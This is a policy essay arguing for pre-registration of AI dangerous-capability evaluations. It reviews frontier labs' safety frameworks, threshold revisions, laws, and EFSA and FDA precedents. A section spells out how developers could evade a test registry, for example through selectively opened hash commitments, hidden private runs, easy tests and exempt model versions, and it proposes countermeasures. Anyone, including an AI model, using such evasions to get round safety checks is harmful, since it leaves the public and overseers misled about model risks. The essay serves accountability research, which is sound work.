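A developer can also use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, to prove that it wrote a plan by a certain date without showing the plan to anybody. A standard public formula turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its code or to make two files with the same code.

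The developer would use it like this:

1. It finishes the plan, including the secret tasks, and adds a long string of random characters at the end.
2. It runs the file through the formula and gets the code.
3. It publishes the code through a registry, which adds the date.
4. It runs the test.
5. It releases the plan and the random characters, to the public or to a reviewer with the right security clearance.
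6. The reader runs the same file through the same formula. If the code matches the published one, the developer hasn't changed a single character since that date.

The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, a rival who knew the whole hacking plan except the threshold could write out 80 versions, with thresholds from 1 to 80, calculate the code for each, and see which one matched.

The developer could use the same 80 versions to cheat. It seals each one with its own random characters and publishes the 80 resulting codes. It then runs the test, and the model takes over 12 networks. The developer reveals only the plan with a threshold of 13 and announces that the model stayed below it. The code matches and the date is genuine, and readers can't tell what the other 79 codes refer to. The developer could do the same with different measures or scoring rules.

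The registry can prevent a developer from depositing many sealed plans and opening only the one that suits its results. It would accept deposits only under the developer's name, give each one a public number, and require a label naming the model and the kind of test. Readers who saw 80 deposits for one hacking test would then ask why. The developer would also have to open every deposit by its reporting date, at least to the registry's staff, and readers would treat an unopened plan as one whose threshold the model had crossed. A developer with an honest reason to revise its plan could deposit a new version before the test, linked to the old one, and open both afterward.

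Even with a counted fingerprint, until the developer opens it, nobody can read the plan, object to a weak threshold, or request changes that would embarrass a developer that had already run the test. A sensible compromise is to publish the threshold and the decision in plain text and seal only the tasks. The count covers only one registry, so readers should give no credit for a fingerprint published elsewhere, such as on the developer's own website.

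## Who already commits to tests and thresholds in advance?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish danger thresholds in advance, but none publicly commits to a list of tests and to reporting every result. The thresholds appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company will identify and manage severe risks. Usually a framework describes a dangerous ability in words, and the company decides later which tests will show whether a model has it. Recent laws mostly require developers to publish and follow such frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute plans its own tests in more detail, but has not promised to publish the plans.

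### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has thresholds for four dangers:

- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage;
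- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all research on AI itself.

A model crosses the second threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Nobody can test that directly, so testers need substitutes, such as quizzes and planning exercises. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers therefore don't know in advance which score would concern Anthropic.

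The decisions attached to the thresholds are also fairly loose. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry, which is stricter. For new biological weapons, it plans to apply at least its current safeguards to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

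Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and logs the differences.

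Anthropic's commitments on reporting are stronger. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its evaluations of the models covered, the results, and a note of each redaction. It also promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described earlier, much as a researcher reports deviations from a registered plan. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. But Anthropic publishes no list of planned tests, so outsiders can't check a Risk Report against one.

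The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. It sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and says it would announce the change publicly.

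The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning evaluations meant to alert it before a model reaches one. This is a sensible way to allow for error, but the framework doesn't list the scores that trigger an alert, so readers can't check whether a model has triggered one.

### A goal with a deadline and a result

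The closest thing to a registered plan among Anthropic's documents concerns the company's safeguards, not a model's abilities. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The goal covered the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would judge success in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and that it was moderately confident of succeeding.

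Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run on its biological weapons filters from April 20 to September 11. The goal's original wording is still online next to the outcome, so anyone can compare them.

The goal is more specific than the thresholds because it names a comparison, a deadline and the form of the report, but it doesn't say how to score the results. If the bounty hunters found 20 minor jailbreaks and Anthropic's system found three serious ones, Anthropic would have to decide which set was more substantial. Anthropic also calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

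### Why Anthropic stopped naming its tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was closer to pre-registration. It relied on evaluations specified in advance, scheduled testing every three months, and required testers to use 1% of compute on elicitation. It also required a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before the company scaled a model to a dangerous level.

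In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the specified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed figures for elicitation and the buffer. It explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

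These are good reasons not to name tests in a policy meant to last for years, but weaker reasons not to register a plan for each model, since each plan could use the best tests available at the time.

When it made the change, Anthropic also disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model could work on its own, without first updating the policy.
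- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track its compliance. The disclosure shows why specific commitments are useful, because employees could check the interval, the tasks and the buffer against what the company had done. Some of the same choices would no longer count as lapses under the more flexible rules.

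In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another advance commitment, which was to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered this too complicated because dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### A security standard narrowed days before use

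On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised the security requirements in its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for models that might help people make weapons. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

The revision narrowed the range of insiders Anthropic had to guard against when protecting a model from theft. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any request than from theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model.

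The argument is plausible, and Anthropic published it. But it doesn't rely on anything learned that month, and the company relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have revised the requirement if Opus 4 had been a year away.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed more often, and the company has now declared that it has met it.

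| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Anthropic finds that Claude Opus 4.6 is below the threshold but says this is getting harder to establish |
| February 24 | A rewritten policy replaces the threshold and the general promise to pause |
| April 2 | Anthropic clarifies that it means faster AI progress, not more productive researchers |
| July 8 | It revises the definition again |
| July 15 | Cut-off date for the August Risk Report, which puts the acceleration below the required level |
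| November 5 | METR publishes its view that the models of July 15 may already have crossed the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

Under the older policy, crossing a threshold led to a definite decision. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still required the specified safeguards before it could deploy a model past a threshold.

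The February rewrite made the promise to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to hold back a model that has passed the automated-research threshold only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close to such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. It can still choose to pause at other times.

Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

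Both can be right. A pause by one company might achieve little, but people who relied on the promise needed it most when keeping it would be difficult. Anthropic changed the rule before any model had, in the company's own assessment, crossed the threshold. Two weeks earlier, though, it had said that ruling out that a model had crossed it took more subjective judgment than it would like. To its credit, it still published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

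The definition also became more demanding. Under the current policy, one way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress, or two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective in a year, because two ordinary years multiply it by nine twice.

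Anthropic clarified in its July 8 revision that this doubling has to show up in the overall pace of progress. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled progress compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Progress also has to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Anthropic requires this because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue.

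Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section near the front on the changed thresholds. In it, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that had seen the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

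*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. In the example above, that would be a factor of about 76 a year instead of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the line by July 15. When a result is this close, small choices about how to measure the pace can change the answer, and a registered analysis plan would have fixed those choices in advance.

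Anthropic announced in an amended stock market filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on a forecast. Acting on a forecast has a clear advantage, since evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research has happened.

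But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, according to Zinner. METR had negotiated the right to disclose redactions, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

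Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and outside review of its Risk Reports, but not a pause. The company says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the July revision, based on a forecast it could have kept private. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the new definition harder to parse but fine. He is more worried by the revised threshold for new biological weapons. Since May, that threshold has covered only models that replace scarce experts, and it might miss other routes to the same harm.

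More broadly, he also expects Anthropic and its competitors to change a threshold or find another way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it is technically below it. He accepts that companies sometimes have good evidence for more lenient rules, but wants a much higher bar for changing the rules when a model is about to trigger one.

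This history can be written because Anthropic logs changes to its policy. Its policy page links to marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, though not for the February rewrite. A developer that kept no log might look more consistent. But the log does not record whether Anthropic's models met the old definition each time a new one replaced it. If Anthropic had stated in August whether its models met the definition in force before July 8, readers could have judged whether the rewording mattered.

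### What the laws require

According to GovAI, these company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws have therefore done more to make frameworks compulsory than to change their contents.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer has to explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds itself. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It doesn't have to announce its tests beforehand or report each one separately.

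A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterward. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires a published framework but not a registered plan for each test.

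Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and describe the safeguards each level would require. If they change their frameworks, they must record how and why. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results, but the public may see only a summary.

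The Code also sets standards for the tests themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result has to reflect what the test was meant to measure, apply outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats the test. Officials can use these standards to challenge a weak test in a model report, but the Code doesn't require companies to register their tests beforehand.

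Outsiders can't compare the US government's voluntary testing framework with the others in detail while the administration refuses to release key documents about it. A developer may have agreed to a testing plan with officials, but the public can't hold either side to a plan it hasn't seen.

### What government testers recommend and do

Official guidance recommends more planning than the laws require. Under the international network's July 2026 document, evaluators should decide why they are running a test and define precisely what they want to measure before developing or running it. They should also write down what they expect each benchmark to measure and keep records of the settings they tried and discarded. The document's glossary describes pre-registration as best practice in AI evaluation and defines it almost exactly as the UK institute does.

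The network also advises evaluators to divide the test questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. This split can leave few questions for the final result, perhaps 25 out of 100. A model that can answer 10% of such questions correctly would then fail all 25 about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if 80 questions remained. The network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more.

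Another recommendation is to label the record of each run as debugging, development or final. If testers attach the label before the run, they can't later describe a disappointing final run as a debugging exercise.

The guidance is narrow, however. The network wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a program or another AI model can score. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks, or the interpretation of results, and it covers AI agents only in part. Evaluators can also follow it without depositing their plans with anyone or publishing every result.

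The network builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers choosing objectives, designing tests, and elicitation in more detail. Both documents are advisory.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes two network members' published ideas that would bring the guidance closer to pre-registration. The French institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. If they wrote this down before testing, they would have a registered threshold. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material such as biological weapons data and jailbreak details.

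The UK AI Security Institute pre-registers its own evaluations, according to Carro and colleagues' paper on PREP-Eval. The institute's account of its early lessons confirms this, at least for the period before it changed its name in February 2025. Its plans include the methods and scoring rules, the risk model behind a test, the comparisons with people or other models, and the headline statements that staff expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can comment on the plans before testing starts.

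Drafting the headlines early could be a useful check, because a reviewer can compare them with the final ones. But the institute keeps the plans internal. It also said that defining in advance which results would put a model above each threshold was a long-term goal.

The table compares who commits to what. "Partly" means that the commitment covers only some tests or leaves important choices open.

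| Who | Announces each test beforehand | Fixes the method beforehand | Says beforehand which result leads to which decision | Reports every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Partly: thresholds in words | Partly: regular Risk Reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI | No | No | Partly: thresholds in words | No |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Partly: thresholds in words | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Partly: quality standards | Partly: risk levels and safeguards that companies define | Partly: model reports to the AI Office |
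| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | Partly: thresholds that companies choose | Partly: summaries of assessments |
| US voluntary framework | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| NIST and the international network | No | Partly: advice to define aims and record changes | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internally | Internally, except final prompts and settings | A long-term goal | No public commitment |

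## How could a developer get around the requirement, and what would stop it?

No AI developer currently has to register all its safety tests and report every result, so nobody has had a reason to evade such a rule. The likely evasions are still fairly easy to predict. Most would leave a plan, a date and a result that look correct in the registry, so outsiders could catch them only with information from other sources, such as computing records or employees.

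### Ways around a registry

The simplest evasion is to run a test privately and register it only if the model passes. In the invented hacking test, a model crosses the threshold by taking over at least four of 80 networks. A model that can take over 5% of such networks has a 43% chance of staying below the threshold. If the developer secretly tries three sets of 80 networks and registers the one where the model took over the fewest, the chance rises to 81%.

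The registry could make private runs less useful by choosing part of the test after the developer has registered. For example, the developer might build 400 networks, and the registry might draw 80 of them at random. The developer could no longer count on a set that happened to favor its model, but it could still use private runs to predict the result and drop a test that looked likely to go badly. Computing records might reveal those runs. The hacking test's 400 tries of up to 24 hours each should leave a large trace, but a quiz of 520 questions might take minutes and look like ordinary use of the model.

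A developer can also register a plan so vague that almost any result fits it, such as a promise to assess hacking ability "with appropriate methods". The registry can refuse plans that lack a main measure, a scoring rule or a threshold. A reviewer could check the wording by inventing a few results and asking two outsiders whether each one crosses the threshold. If the outsiders disagree, the plan is too vague. This check doesn't work for elicitation, because a reviewer has to know a lot about hacking tests to judge whether the promised effort is serious.

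If a developer registers 30 tests and reports the eight that went well, a registry that counts registered tests will show that 22 results are missing. In medicine, results have often stayed unpublished even when such gaps were visible. A stricter rule would treat a safety case as incomplete until it covered every registered test. The developer could then withdraw tests and blame faulty software, and nobody could tell a broken test from one with an alarming result without seeing the logs.

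A developer could follow the rules and still register only tests that the model is bound to pass. Suppose safe models pass a test 99% of the time and dangerous ones 95%. Even if the tests are independent, ten registered passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.5, while a single pass on a test with rates of 90% and 30% triples them. The registry could require each test to detect a model already known to be dangerous, or let outsiders choose some of the tests. But a test that detects a known danger may miss a new kind, and outsiders may not know how to test for it.

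A developer may also run its most revealing tests on versions of the model that the rule doesn't cover. If the rule applies only to released models, the developer can test an early version, find that it takes over 12 networks, train it further, and release it under a new name without mentioning the result. The rule could instead cover every version built from the same base model, including those that only employees use. But developers run quick checks on many intermediate versions during training, and listing them all would make the important tests hard to find in the registry. Any cut-off that keeps the registry readable would exempt some tests, and the developer could move its revealing work into that exempt group.

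Late changes to the plan are the easiest evasion to detect, but perhaps the hardest to judge. A registry can keep dated copies of every version and refuse changes once testing starts, but the developer could still change the plan the day before, when it may already know from private runs how the test will go. A ban on late changes would block honest corrections. The developer could report its results under both versions of the plan, unless the change replaces the tasks and it never runs the original ones.

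### Food companies have to announce their studies

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judges the safety of products such as pesticides and new foods largely from studies that companies run or commission. Like AI developers, these companies usually hope to find no harm. A citizens' initiative to ban the weedkiller glyphosate drew attention to the secrecy of industry studies, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) required companies to announce them.

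Since March 27, 2021, Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law has required companies to notify EFSA of every study they commission or carry out to support an application. The notification must give the study's title, scope, laboratory, and starting and planned completion dates, and EFSA asks for it before the study starts. Laboratories in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same study, so a company that wanted to hide one would need the laboratory's cooperation. Laboratories outside the EU have this duty only where agreements with their countries provide for it.

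The penalty for a breach is delay:

- If an application relies on a study that the company didn't notify, the application is invalid. The company can notify the study and resubmit, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts checking the application.
- If the company notified a study and left it out of the application, the application is also invalid. The company must submit every notified study and wait six months.
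- If EFSA discovers during its assessment that part of a notified study is missing, it stops the clock until six months after it receives all the data.

The company can avoid these penalties if it has a valid justification. EFSA's *Webinar on Novel Food Applications* (2023) lists excuses that the agency rejects, including not knowing the rule. The agency also rejects the claim that a study was originally only for research if the laboratory followed the standard methods for regulatory safety tests. If a company says it had not planned to sell the food in Europe, EFSA wants evidence, such as a filing with a foreign regulator.

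An AI registry could classify a test by how the developer ran it rather than by its label. If engineers ran the full set of hacking tasks with the official scoring program, the run would count as a safety test even if they had labeled it "research". They could get around this by changing a few tasks, so the registry would also need a rule for near-copies.

### What the European rule has achieved

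EFSA enforces the rule. Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*, examined 292 applications to sell novel foods, which are foods that people in the EU didn't eat to a significant degree before May 1997. EFSA had rejected 30 of the applications for breaking Article 32b, after an average of 297 days. These included 10 of the 39 applications submitted in 2022 and 7 of the 34 submitted in 2023. The apparent fall may mean that companies had learned the rule, but EFSA had also relaxed it, and some later applications were still waiting for a decision when data collection ended in October 2024.

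Early on, most violations of the rule were late notifications. Meat.Milk's *EFSA has rejected a large number of applications for authorizations for foods* (2023), an article on a trade website, reports that EFSA had rejected 10 of the first 19 applications it checked. Those ten relied on 74 studies covered by the rule, and the companies had properly notified EFSA of only five. They reported 71% late and 22% not at all. Most of the late or unreported studies were routine analyses of what a food contains and how well it keeps, while companies generally reported their animal and human safety studies on time.

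Almagro and Gosálbez (2023), in *Novel Foods*, attribute the rejections to confusion about what counted as a study. They are consultants to the industry, but what EFSA did next supports their account. In 2023, it exempted analyses of a food's composition and its physical and chemical properties, along with studies that only validate a laboratory method. Studies from before March 27, 2021 were already exempt. Tests of how well a food keeps still count, but a company can notify a series of measurements as one study.

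Some companies object to the burden. NutraIngredients' *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025) reports that food industry groups want the EU to reshape the regulation to help Europe stay competitive. The European Ombudsman also looked into a complaint about the penalties for late notification (*How the European Commission and the European Food Safety Authority*, 2024) and closed the inquiry in December 2024 without finding maladministration.

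These figures show that a regulator can get companies to take a registration rule seriously without fines, by refusing to start work, but not whether companies now hide fewer unfavorable studies. They also show how much trouble a vague definition can cause. If an AI registry required an entry for every "evaluation", it would probably catch many engineers who had just been careless before it caught a company that was hiding results.

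The rule also has gaps that would matter for AI. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it receives an application, so if a company drops a food after a bad result, the public may never learn that the study existed. The AI equivalent would be a model that a developer tests, decides not to release, and keeps using internally. Companies can also withdraw a notified study from the database if they give a reason. EFSA's *The Novel Food Application Process* (2025) lists failure to mention withdrawn studies as a common error in applications.

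A title and a scope don't commit a company to much. EFSA has guidance on which data an application needs, but before a first application its staff may not endorse a hypothesis or advise on the design of a particular study. But a company that wants to renew an existing authorization must describe how it will carry out its new studies, and EFSA then asks the public for comments and advises on the design.

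### When the regulator agrees to the plan

American drug companies can get the advance review of a study's design that EFSA doesn't offer. Under the FDA's Special Protocol Assessment, a company asks the agency to agree to a trial's design and size before the trial starts. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) says the agreement covers the elements most important for approval, such as who can enter the trial, the dose, the outcome measures and the planned analyses. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. Trials that have already begun don't qualify.

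Once the trial begins, the FDA can change its position on the agreed elements only if the company consents in writing or the head of the FDA division that reviews the drug decides that a substantial scientific issue has emerged since the trial began and is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. Examples include new doubts about the outcome measure, a safety problem with similar drugs, and the discovery that the company left out relevant facts when it asked for the agreement.

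The company can depart from the plan, but if it changes the main measure or the type of patient without the FDA's consent, the agency is no longer bound. Small changes, such as editorial ones, usually don't matter. Following the plan exactly doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA judges the application as a whole.

From 1997 through 2016, the FDA's main drug center made more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. One of those rescinded was with Amarin, whose ANCHOR trial measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. According to a later summary listed with Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail Of SPA* (2009), the FDA had stopped accepting lower triglycerides as a sign of lower heart risk. So even if Amarin followed its plan perfectly, its trial could have measured the wrong outcome.

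An AI regulator could offer developers a similar bargain. If a developer followed the agreed plan and the model stayed below the threshold, the regulator would promise not to call the test inadequate later without new evidence. This would give developers a reason to write precise plans, which a rule that requires only a title and a scope doesn't give them.

The regulator could commit itself to a test too small to detect a danger, which would suit the developer. A reviewer would therefore have to ask how likely each plan is to catch a dangerous model. New elicitation methods can also make a test look weak within months, so an agreement should probably cover one model and then expire. FDA experts generally discuss these plans in private, and an AI regulator that did the same would lose the benefit of public objections.

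| Evasion | European notification rule | Special Protocol Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing privately first | EU laboratories must report the study too | Excludes trials that have begun |
| Vague plan | Accepts a title and a scope for new products | The FDA reviews the main elements |
| Registering many, reporting few | Application is invalid if a notified study is missing | Covers one trial at a time |
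| Easy tests | Guidance says which data companies need | The FDA can refuse to agree |
| Moving work outside the rule | Rejects many "research only" excuses | Companies can choose not to take part |
| Changing the plan late | Little detail to change | The FDA is no longer bound |

The two schemes complement each other. An AI registry that combined them would require an entry for every important test and a detailed, agreed plan for the few tests that decide whether a developer can release a model.

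### Who would do the checking?

A regulator that held the registry could compare the plans with the reports and ask for any missing results. EFSA has leverage because companies can't sell a novel food in the EU without authorization. An AI regulator with no power to delay a release could only publish a list of missing results and hope that customers or investors cared. The regulator would also see only what was submitted to the registry. Developers run most of their tests in-house, so there is often no outside laboratory to file a second notification. A cloud company that rents computers to a developer could report how much computing the developer used, but usually wouldn't know which test was running.

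Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a developer's staff and see records of how it allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. These audits would cover the whole organization, including models that only employees use, which would make it harder for the developer to hide unfavorable work.

An auditor could take a random sample of test runs from the company's logs and ask for the registered plan behind each one. If the logs show 200 test runs and the developer left five of them out of the registry, an auditor who checks 50 has a 77% chance of finding at least one of the five. The chance is zero if the developer also removed those five from the logs.

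Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. For now, an auditor can find an unregistered test in the records a company provides, but can't prove that the records are complete.

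They recommend that auditors pre-register their own protocols, including the questions, measures and success criteria, to keep early findings from influencing the conclusions. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and to change the scope of an audit as they learn more. Otherwise, a company could agree to a narrow audit and meet its commitments "in form but not in substance".

These recommendations conflict only if a registered protocol limits what an auditor may look at. Suppose an auditor registers a check of the hacking test and then finds records of a biology test that nobody announced. The auditor should investigate the biology test, report it as an unplanned finding, and still complete the hacking check. Auditors could be allowed to add to the scope at any time but not to drop a registered question without explaining why. This would stop a company from persuading an auditor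 to quietly drop an awkward question.

Auditors also need protection from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors may expect future work to depend on favorable findings even if their current fee doesn't, and that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They called for progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits, but here they are asking for limits on auditors.

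Employees are the most likely to know about a test missing from both the registry and the logs, because some of them ran it. A public registry would make their knowledge more useful, because an auditor could privately ask each engineer a yes-or-no question: whether they had run any major test of the model that was not on the list. Without a registry, an engineer who disliked a model report would have to argue that it was misleading, which is a matter of judgment.

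This works only if the engineers can see the list and answer safely. A developer could circulate its registered plans and results to many employees, as Anthropic does with its full Risk Reports. But it could still give a sensitive test to a very small team, whose members would know they would be suspected if anyone reported it. Employee reports are therefore a useful addition to audits but a poor replacement for them.

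### Should outsiders run the tests instead?

There is a good case for spending less effort on developers' plans and more on independent tests. If outsiders choose the tests, run them and publish the results, a developer gains little by writing vague plans or hiding its own failures. Independent testing also addresses the problem of developers choosing easy tests, which may be the most serious gap in registration because the rules allow it.

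The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that helped fund the 153-person biology trial, distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's work from outsiders who use their own methods. The first group can rerun the developer's tests, review its methods, or examine the argument from the results to the conclusion. They sometimes find that a developer has emphasized supportive data and dismissed contradictory findings.

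Each kind of check has limits. Rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and a model may answer differently the second time. A review of methods can't catch mistakes made during the test. Someone who examines the developer's argument works from documents that describe how the safeguards are meant to work, not how well they work. Outsiders who run their own tests avoid many of these problems and may find dangers the developer never considered.

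But independent testers often lack the time and access to do this well. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers. They can't examine its inner workings or train it further to bring out hidden abilities, so they may miss dangers that the developer's own staff could find. Finding nothing in a few days of such testing is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, even if the testers are completely independent.

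The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. Its members have an interest in keeping control of the testing, but its reason is sound. Developers also make many decisions during training, such as which models employees may use, before any outsider has seen the model.

Outside testers can be selective too. They may choose the gentlest wording for a finding if they depend on developers' invitations, or the most alarming wording if they depend on publicity, so they should also register their plans.

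If testers have weeks with a model, deep access and a guaranteed right to publish, their results will probably protect readers better than any plan the developer could write. Few testers have all three, so for now, much of the evidence will still come from developers' own tests. Outsiders could still rerun a few of those tests, chosen at random after the developer has reported its results. *Expanding External Access* argues that developers can't pick out their best runs if outsiders have lasting access to the same version of a model and can repeat the tests. Outsiders would need the exact prompts and scoring rules as well as the model, and the Frontier Model Forum says such complete documentation is often difficult to get. A developer that had registered a detailed plan would already have written most of that documentation.
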